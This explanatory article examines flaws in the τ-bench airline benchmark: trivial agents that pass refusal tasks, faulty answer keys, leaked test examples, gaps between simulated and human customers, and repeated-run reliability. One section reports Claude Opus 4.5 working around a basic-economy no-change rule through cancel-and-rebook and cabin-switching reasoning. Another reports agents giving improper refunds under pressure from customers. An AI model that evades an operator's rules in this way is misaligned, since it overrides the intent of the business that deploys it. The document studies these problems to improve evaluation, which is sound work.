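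*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, so a task is invalid if an agent can solve it by finding the answer in a leftover file. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent solved the task, which rules out a grader that accepts a booking for the wrong passenger. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

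τ-bench's main flaw concerns requests that the airline forbids. In 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the correct result is an unchanged database and the agent doesn't have to give the customer any particular information, so an agent that ends the conversation without reading the request passes. That gives it 38%, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o.

The do-nothing agent compares even better with other agents on pass^k, which measures repeated success. It behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% whether it has to pass four or eight times in a row, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass^4 was 22.5%.

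A second trivial agent, which sends the customer the entire database, passes 40% of the airline tasks. It passes one more task than the first agent because the grader only checks whether the agent's messages contain a short piece of text. On the retail tasks, where few requests end in a refusal, the first agent passes 6% and the second passes 9.6%.

GPT-4o scored below these 38 points, so it must have made changes in some of the tasks that required none. These tasks therefore test restraint, even if they don't test understanding. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares ways to grade τ²-bench, identifies refusal tasks as the ones where judging the outcome and judging the behaviour give different results.

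A grader could also check the agent's reason for refusing, as TREK's grader does. The checklist suggests the easier remedy of publishing a trivial agent's score beside the others, which would show readers that a score of 40% on this test may mean very little.

The checklist did not reveal a larger problem with the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for correct answer keys and solvable tasks because the original paper described how its developers had verified them by hand. Other researchers then checked the keys directly.

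### Keys that fail the right answer

In *SABER*, an Amazon study, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task and listed 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. A correct agent could fail some of these tasks.

The first task has an error in its answer key. A group of travellers wants to pay with several travel certificates, but the airline accepts only one per reservation, so the agent should cancel the reservation and book each person separately. Two of the travellers are Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, according to the customer's instructions, but the answer key has bookings for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead. An agent would therefore fail for booking the right people and could match the key only by leaving Raj and Liam without tickets.

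In the second, the answer key contradicts the policy. A customer, Ethan Martin, complains about a delayed flight, and the key requires the agent to send him a $150 certificate. The policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. Martin wants to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. In the corrected version, the agent looks up his details and offers no compensation, so an agent that did nothing would now pass.

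In the third type of error, found in two tasks, the answer key requires cancelling a reservation for a date that has already passed, since it is always 15 May 2024 in the sandbox. A sensible agent would leave the reservation alone and fail the task. Cuadron and colleagues also removed a cancellation from what appear to be the same two tasks, but their reason was that the key included no eligibility check or request for confirmation before the cancellation.

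Other answer keys accept only one of several good answers. In one task, the customer asks for the second-cheapest flight, and the original key allowed only one pair of flights even though more than one fits the request. The instructions given to the simulated customer can cause similar problems. In 31 of the 50 tasks, they lacked enough detail, such as which of two credit cards to use.

A separate audit found faults in 25 tasks, a similar total. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read records of the agents' conversations and tool calls, looking for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. The second pattern is especially suspicious because stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely difficult. Of the 25 tasks, nine had answer keys that conflicted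 with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Kirgis and colleagues discovered the Amazon audit only after finishing their own, so the agreement between the two is good evidence that the faults are real. Both teams judged the same 20 tasks faulty and cleared the same 21. They disagreed on the other nine, including five of the 26 tasks that Amazon cleared but Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty. Amazon's figure of 24 faulty tasks is therefore one team's judgement, not an exact count.

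LLM judges could not settle which tasks were faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but also 12 that they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the first group and nine of the second.

Some of the corrections are also debatable. In one task, the customer says that someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original answer key, the agent only looks up the reservation, but in the corrected key, the agent cancels it. The correction seems to reward an agent for believing a claim it has not verified, and a real airline might well prefer the original answer.

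### Scores with and without the faulty tasks

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks lists 13 agents, with scores from 21.3% to 58.8% and an average of 44%. The corresponding page for the 26 clean tasks also lists 13 agents, with scores from 32.1% to 83.1% and an average of 62%. If these are the same agents, they passed only about a quarter of the 24 faulty tasks on average.

The effect is larger when agents have to succeed repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues calculated pass^5 for 13 models. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 they considered sound. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, which means that agents sometimes matched a faulty answer key but almost never did so five times in a row.

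Removing tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average score even if those tasks were hard but free of errors. Two other comparisons avoid this problem by correcting the tasks instead of removing them. The first three rows below come from Cuadron and colleagues, and the other three come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which used τ²-bench and Anthropic's own corrections.

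| Model | Before correction | After correction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The corrections changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Of the first three models, GPT-5 scored lowest on the original tasks and highest on the corrected ones. The differences between the original scores were small enough to be due to chance, but a gain of almost 34 points is too large for that. A company that chose its agent using the original scores could easily have picked the weakest of the three.

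Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored roughly 70% on the airline tasks before Anthropic corrected them, and their scores were ten points apart afterwards. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the original τ-bench limited airline scores to roughly 70%. They say the same problems remained in τ²-bench, even though Sierra's researchers had revised some of its tasks.

The gains come partly from easier conversations, because the Amazon team added missing details to the customers' instructions as well as correcting the answer keys. Anthropic corrected the test after seeing where its own model lost points, so its version may suit that model better than others. The company has submitted its corrections to the benchmark's developers, so outsiders can check them.

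### Test tasks in an agent's prompt

On 8 December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew its results from an agent called Few Shot because test tasks had leaked. The leaderboard kept the results from a simpler agent that uses tools but not Few Shot's worked examples.

Leaked examples are especially helpful when a test's answer key contains errors. An agent that reads the policy carefully has no reason to send Ethan Martin $150, but one that has seen the recorded solution can copy it. The leak could therefore have raised scores on tasks that an agent without the leaked examples would almost always fail. The leaderboard no longer shows the withdrawn scores, so it is not clear how much they were inflated.

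The fault was in the software around the models, so removing the agent fixed it. Deleting a file would not help if a model had learned the tasks during training.

Even with the examples, the Few Shot agent made expensive mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists several. With Claude Opus 4.1, the agent booked all of a customer's flights in business class, although the customer wanted the return flights in economy. With o4-mini, it booked business class for someone who had asked for the cheapest economy flight. With GPT-5, it charged the wrong payment method. On a real booking, the customer would have had to notice each of these errors and get the money back.

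### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy rule

In τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found ways to change basic economy bookings where the answer key expected a refusal. One relied on two policy rules that together let customers with these tickets pay for a higher cabin and then change their flights.

In one example, the model planned to upgrade the customer's cabin and then change the flight. In its written reasoning, it called this idea a possible fix ("Wait—this could be a solution!") and concluded that the plan was within policy. After changing the flight, it could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin. When it cancelled and rebooked instead, it reasoned that this did not count as a modification.

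The model looked for such routes without being told to, and Anthropic saw this behaviour in several versions. The company says the behaviour appeared to come from empathy. When a simulated customer had to travel at a different time after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning.

On one reading, the model did what a good human agent would do. It read the policy closely, broke none of its stated rules and found the customer a flight. The Amazon audit supports this reading. One of its corrected tasks describes the policy as requiring basic economy tickets to be upgraded to economy before they can be changed, and the answer key includes that sequence. By that standard, the model failed some τ²-bench tasks for an answer that another version of the test marks as correct.

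On the other reading, the model defeated the purpose of the rule against changing basic economy tickets. Airlines sell these tickets cheaply because customers give up the right to change them, and the restriction has little effect if an agent offers every customer a way around it. Anthropic itself describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

The second reading is more convincing when the agent moves the customer back to basic economy at the end, because the customer then holds a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. A customer who stays in economy has paid for a ticket that allows changes. For the simple upgrade, the test cannot show which reading is right, because the airline is fictional and there is nothing to consult beyond its written policy and the answer key.

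A real airline has intentions behind its rules, and the model respected the purpose of the rule once Anthropic had written that purpose into the policy. Its low score on these tasks therefore understates how well it can read and follow a policy. The score also shows that the model may look for exceptions when a customer is upset, which an airline would want to know before deploying it.

### Which errors raise a score and which lower it

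Wrong names, answer keys that contradict the policy, and dates in the past nearly always make scores understate an agent's ability, because the agent has to do something wrong to match the key. These errors lower careful agents' scores the most. Empty answer keys and leaked examples make scores overstate ability, since an agent can pass without understanding the request. Vague instructions mainly make scores more random, but they also lower them on average, because only one of several reasonable choices counts as correct.

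The audits corrected tasks that fail good work much more thoroughly than tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because they mainly looked for good work that had failed. Kirgis and colleagues told their LLM judges to stop if the agent had passed. Excluding the 24 faulty tasks therefore leaves in most of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Only four of the original answer keys that Cuadron and colleagues list for the faulty tasks leave the database unchanged, so at least 15 of the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes should be among the 26 clean ones. That would give it a score of about 58%, higher than five of the 13 agents on Princeton's clean list.

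A high score on the clean tasks can also hide a weakness that would matter to an airline. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers used an LLM judge to find the conversations in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. An airline that compared only their scores would have missed this difference.

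## Real people in place of simulated customers

An agent completed 63.6% of the tasks in τ-bench when people played the customers, and up to 77.8% when language models did. A second study, limited to retail tasks, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Simulated customers therefore seem somewhat easier to serve than people, but how much easier depends on which model plays the customer and who the people are.

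### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks (50 airline and 115 retail). They gave each participant the customer's instructions and had them chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task once, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

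GPT-5 checked how well each participant followed the instructions, and the researchers kept only the conversations it approved. In a test on 51 conversations, it approved 36, and one of the researchers agreed with 34 of those. The filter removes conversations in which participants ignored their role, but may also remove some of the confusion a real airline would have to deal with.

One airline task shows how differently people and models play a customer. The customer, Omar Rossi, wants to add three bags to a trip from New York to Chicago and change the passenger. The person playing him gave the agent the number of a trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, then another number, and replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised for not knowing the number and asked the agent to find the trip. It also told the agent to add three bags to a trip from Seattle to Dallas,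 which few paying customers would do.

### An index of resemblance

Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each model resembled the participants. For each kind of behaviour, they compared how often it occurred with the model (M) and with people (H):

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

Identical rates score 100. The table applies the formula to four of the published averages for GPT-4o.

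| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Changes approach or asks for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The researchers averaged such measures into four scores, for style, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the model as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures whether the model rates the agent as people do. The similarity index is the plain average of all six.

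DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so the gap between the model and people is much larger than the normal variation between groups of people. The four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation did worse, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2. More capable models didn't always resemble people more closely either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

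A company that only wants to know how often its agent succeeds should be careful with this index. It includes style measures, such as the use of long dashes, that probably make no difference to whether an agent can change a booking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to those with people as one group of participants' rates were to another's. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but reproduced the success rates much less accurately.

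Telling a model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with real people.

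### Why the agent did worse with people

The agent succeeded more often with most of the 27 general-purpose models that simulated customers than with real people. Zhou and colleagues call these simulators an "easy mode" because they give complete information early and rarely express annoyance. The paper reports similar broad gaps in the airline and retail tasks but no separate success rate for the airline tasks.

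The agent accounts for only part of the difference. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reanalysed 483 of the human conversations, leaving out tasks that the benchmark's developers had since removed. They used a language model to identify the cause of each failure, and a researcher checked samples of its work. The agent's success rate was 61%, or 75% after they excluded failures caused by the customer or the test software. These figures imply that the agent caused only about half of the failures.

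In what appears to be the conversation about Omar Rossi's bags, Kantharuban and Mueller blamed the customer for giving the wrong reservation number and asking for four bags in total instead of three. Zhou and colleagues had presented the same exchange as a customer's reaction to an agent that retrieved the wrong reservation. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different conclusions about the agent.

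Role-playing also creates failures that would not exist in real life. If a participant misreads the instructions and asks for four bags, an agent that adds four bags fails, because the answer key lists three. A traveller who really wanted four would be satisfied. The success rate may therefore be lower with role-players than with travellers pursuing their own plans.

Even so, participants' mistakes don't seem to explain the whole gap. The agent in Kantharuban and Mueller's study succeeded 70% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, nine points more than with people. After the same exclusions, the gap was six points (81% versus 75%). The comparison is rough because the exclusions removed different tasks from each group.

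A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it does with people. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the customer, the success rate fell to 40%. Zhou and colleagues found that all four specialised models produced lower success rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions.

### Customers who disagree with the automatic grade

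After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers were only weakly related to the automatic grade, which depends mainly on the final database. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check and 67% of those that passed. In the other 33% of passing conversations, they considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful.

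Some of the 33% may be correct refusals. One survey answer was that the task failed because of a policy the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with that answer passed the automatic check. In those that passed, the customer's account of what happened probably matched the grader's result, even though the customer did not get what they wanted.

Neither the participants nor the automatic check can establish which conversations really succeeded. The check marks some good work as wrong because of the faulty tasks. The participants could not see the database, so they mostly had to rely on what the agent told them. If the agent charged the wrong card, a participant might leave satisfied because they would never receive the statement that would show a real customer the mistake.

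The automatic grade was also a poor predictor of how people felt about the service. Participants gave almost the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality whether or not the agent had passed, so an airline would need to measure satisfaction separately.

Asking a language model to fill in the survey does not solve this. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

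### A change of simulator, dialect and age

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They used GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing the same agent could therefore report scores almost nine points apart.

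This effect persists with newer models. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and can ask a user for help, tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 with three simulators. The agent's score ranged from 39.2 to 44.5 depending on the simulator. A manual review found only four wrong replies among 312 from the default simulator, so even a simulator that rarely errs can make a test easier or harder than another would.

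Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% of those with simulated customers on the same tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 45.2% figure on its own is weak evidence of how current agents perform.

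The US participants described themselves as either White and mostly speaking Standard American English or Black and mostly speaking African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives the agent's success rate with each group.

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
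| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Dialect and race coincide completely in this sample, so the study cannot show that wording alone caused the gap. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, about half as many as the others.

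The simulated customers' average of 50.0% almost matches the result for speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. A company that tested its agent only with simulators would not notice that the agent served AAVE speakers much worse. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

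### Whether simulators understate success on hard tasks

Similar averages can hide large differences on particular tasks. To measure these, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulatorsᵢ|.

Here, i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The researchers ran each task five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, and grouped the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They then chose three tasks from each level. An error of zero would mean that people and simulators produced the same success rate at every level.

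The error for US participants was 15.1 points, and two difficulty levels accounted for more than half of it. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The researchers concluded that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones.

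The first part of this conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators inflate success. At a level where the simulated success rate is 0%, the rate with real people can't be lower, so any difference has to look like an underestimate. For the same reason, any difference at the 100% level has to look like an overestimate.

Regression to the mean makes the problem worse. Tasks chosen for their extreme results tend to give less extreme ones when rerun, because some of the original results were due to luck. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

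A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7. The table compares this with the two results Seshadri and colleagues give for US participants.

| Simulated successes | Measured rate | Expected true rate with simulators | Rate with US participants |
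|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean would explain about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderately difficult ones. Across all six difficulty levels, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still have an expected calibration error of about 8.6 points. That is more than half of the 15.1 points for US participants as a whole, most of the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, and less than half of the 20.3 points for AAVE speakers.

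These estimates depend on the assumed spread of success rates, and with only three tasks per level, chance could have a large effect. The study does include a useful check on the estimates. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran the tasks five more times, 11 of the 18 moved to another difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on how the simulator behaves. But under the same assumption, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even with the original prompt.

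Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by basing each task's difficulty on the agent's average success with all 31 simulators. GPT-4o's calibration error with this method was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between groups of participants. That 9.6 is lower than 15.1 is consistent with unstable difficulty levels having caused the higher figure, but doesn't prove it, because the studies used different agents and tasks.

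Simulator mistakes may still lead to understated success rates on the hardest tasks. They made some of the airline tasks in *τ²-bench* impossible, and in *AURA* (2025), a study of satisfaction with planning agents, GPT-4o departed from its instructions when playing the customer in 11 of 50 τ-bench airline conversations. If a simulator misreads the same instruction every time, the agent fails every time, while at least some people would read it correctly.

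Such mistakes seem to be getting rarer. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests a bank's support agent, reviewers found mistakes that could block the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. If simulators become more accurate but stay as cooperative, they will probably overstate success even more.

The two studies mostly agree, since the agent did better on average with simulated customers in both. The difference in Seshadri and colleagues' study was only 4.8 points, and small changes to the simulator's prompt had at least as large an effect. For example, the agent averaged 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8% when the simulated customer had an Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian name and location, respectively.

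### Customers with nothing to lose

All the participants were playing a role, with no trip or money of their own at stake, and the second study included no travel tasks. A traveler about to miss a connection might be less patient than a paid participant, but might also read a confirmation more carefully before agreeing to it.

An assigned role also removes the decision whether to buy. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model classified both that message and the real one.

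The simulator closely matched the customers who eventually paid. Customers who did not pay showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages, but only 13.5% of the messages simulated for them did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, because it then became too reluctant when playing customers who bought.

In τ-bench, a simulated customer instructed to book a flight under $500 will normally book one if the agent finds it. A real traveller might abandon the purchase and take the train instead. The benchmark can't show whether an agent would accept that decision or keep offering flights.

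Each study also had people talk to only one agent, so neither shows whether the agent that ranks first with simulated customers would also do so with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers. They recommend that developers compare agents broadly with simulated customers, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

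## Repeated runs: the Princeton reliability study

In a Princeton University study, Rabanser and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench. The newest agents completed about 80% of the tasks, but they passed some runs and failed others on four to six of them. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents have become much more accurate since 2024 but only a little more reliable. The airline results support this for consistency, although 26 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. Some of the study's other measures are easy to pass or improve automatically as accuracy rises.

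### Fifteen models under changed conditions

The final version of the study appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the airline tasks that the Amazon audit had cleared and GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

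The researchers report running each task five times under the same conditions. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with faulty tools, and with reformatted data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a separate project, also treats repeated runs, varied wording, and failing tools as parts of reliability that a single success rate leaves out.

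The four dimensions of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety come from industries in which failures can kill people. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which must respond identically every time a shutdown is needed. The table shows the twelve metrics the study uses to measure these dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

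| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task |
| | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's ÷ length of the longer one |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
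| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Formats | Accuracy with altered data formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
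| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 0 or 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity when it did break one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays separate because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

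### Solving a task in four runs out of five

If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, its success rate p is 0.8 and its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)², or 0.36. With three successes the score is 0.04, and with five it is 1. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because the metric measures whether the result is the same each time, not whether it is right. This is the main difference from pass^k, which rewards only repeated success.

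The formula is a rescaled variance. A result that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in an earlier version of this calculation, so consistency scores from that version are not comparable with the ones below.

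The next table shows results for seven of the 15 agents on the airline tasks. The figures for Google's models come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the others come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Agent | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Rewording | Faults | Formats | Calibration |
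|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
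| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The mixed-results column is calculated from the published scores. All seven accuracies correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 78, which suggests three runs of the 26 tasks, not the five the paper describes. With three runs, a task with mixed results always has a consistency score of 1/9, so the number of such tasks can be calculated from the overall consistency score.

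Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 had almost the same accuracy, with 46 and 47 successes out of 78, but Gemini's results were mixed on eight tasks and GPT-5.2's on six. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The March 2026 results, which appear to come from five runs per task, show a clearer difference in consistency between two agents with similar accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 67.7% accuracy for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and the *Benchmark* page lists another agent at 65.4%. The old consistency scores match the share of tasks with the same result in every run, which was 14 of 26 for GPT-5.2 and 8 of 26 for the other agent. Under the corrected formula, GPT-5.2 would score between 0.56 and 0.70, and the other agent between 0.34 and 0.56.

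A more accurate agent can also be less consistent. In the final results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than 11 points more accurate than GPT-5.2, but it passed in some runs and failed in others on ten tasks, compared with six for GPT-5.2. The figures imply that Gemini passed every run on 12 to 15 tasks and GPT-5.2 did so on 12 or 13, so Gemini may not have solved any more tasks reliably.

Consistency means little without accuracy, because an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 for consistency, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time.

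Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all the models. That is fair for an airline agent that grants a refund one day and refuses it the next, but the results are far from random. An agent with the same 80% chance of success on every task would have an average consistency score of about 0.57 over three runs, while the three newest agents in the table scored 0.79 or more. Most of their failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks.

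Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents also chose similar actions in each run but took them in a different order. For example, an agent might look up the customer, look up the reservation, search for flights and change the booking. If it swaps the two lookups in the next run, it scores 1 for its choice of actions but 0.5 for their order. Swapping the lookups is harmless, but cancelling a ticket before finding a new seat would not be.

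Some of the variation comes from outside the agent. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it, but the simulated customer is also a language model and may word its messages differently each time.

### Typos, abbreviations and a missing word

The researchers tested rewording by having GPT-4o write five new versions of each task's instructions. The main results use a style meant to imitate real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the airline tests, the researchers also told the simulated customer to keep using that style during the conversation.

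Rewording separated the models more than any other test of robustness. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 82% to about 69%. Rabanser and colleagues say most leading models coped well with rewording on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. They think this is because the airline's tools leave few ways to act on a misunderstanding. On the open web, an agent that misreads a request can pursue the wrong search for many steps.

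Some of the lost accuracy may come from rewording that leaves out details of the request. In one published example, a traveller wants to fly from New York to Seattle with three checked bags. One rewritten version mentions "a few bags with me", three in total, but omits that the traveller wants to check them. An agent could reasonably ask about the bags or assume that some are hand luggage. The example uses a stronger style of rewriting than the main results do, but the only filtering the paper describes removes formatting errors and very short versions.

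For the format test, a program changed how the tools presented the same information. For example, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 because its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.1%, a drop of less than two tasks out of 26. The researchers note that real systems change in more disruptive ways, such as when a booking interface is replaced by a new version.

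All three robustness scores are relative to the agent's normal accuracy, so a weak agent can score well because its accuracy has little room to fall. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 for robustness to rewording while completing only a fifth of the tasks.

### Why the tool faults were mild

Most models scored close to 1 on the fault test, which Rabanser and colleagues call a ceiling effect. The published code suggests that agents rarely had to deal with a fault, even though each tool call has a 20% chance of triggering one.

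When a fault occurs, the program around the tool retries the call up to three times. The chances of success are 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Only then does the agent receive the fault. The share of calls that end this way is

0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021, or about 2%.

In a conversation with ten tool calls, an agent would have about an 81% chance of seeing no fault. According to the paper, the agent may retry a failed call, but in the code the retries happen before the agent learns that anything went wrong.

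The faults that do reach an agent are mostly easy to recognise. Nine in ten are explicit failures, such as a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent has made too many requests. The rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies, which are more dangerous because an agent could take an empty list to mean there are no flights. An agent would receive such a reply in about one of every 500 calls.

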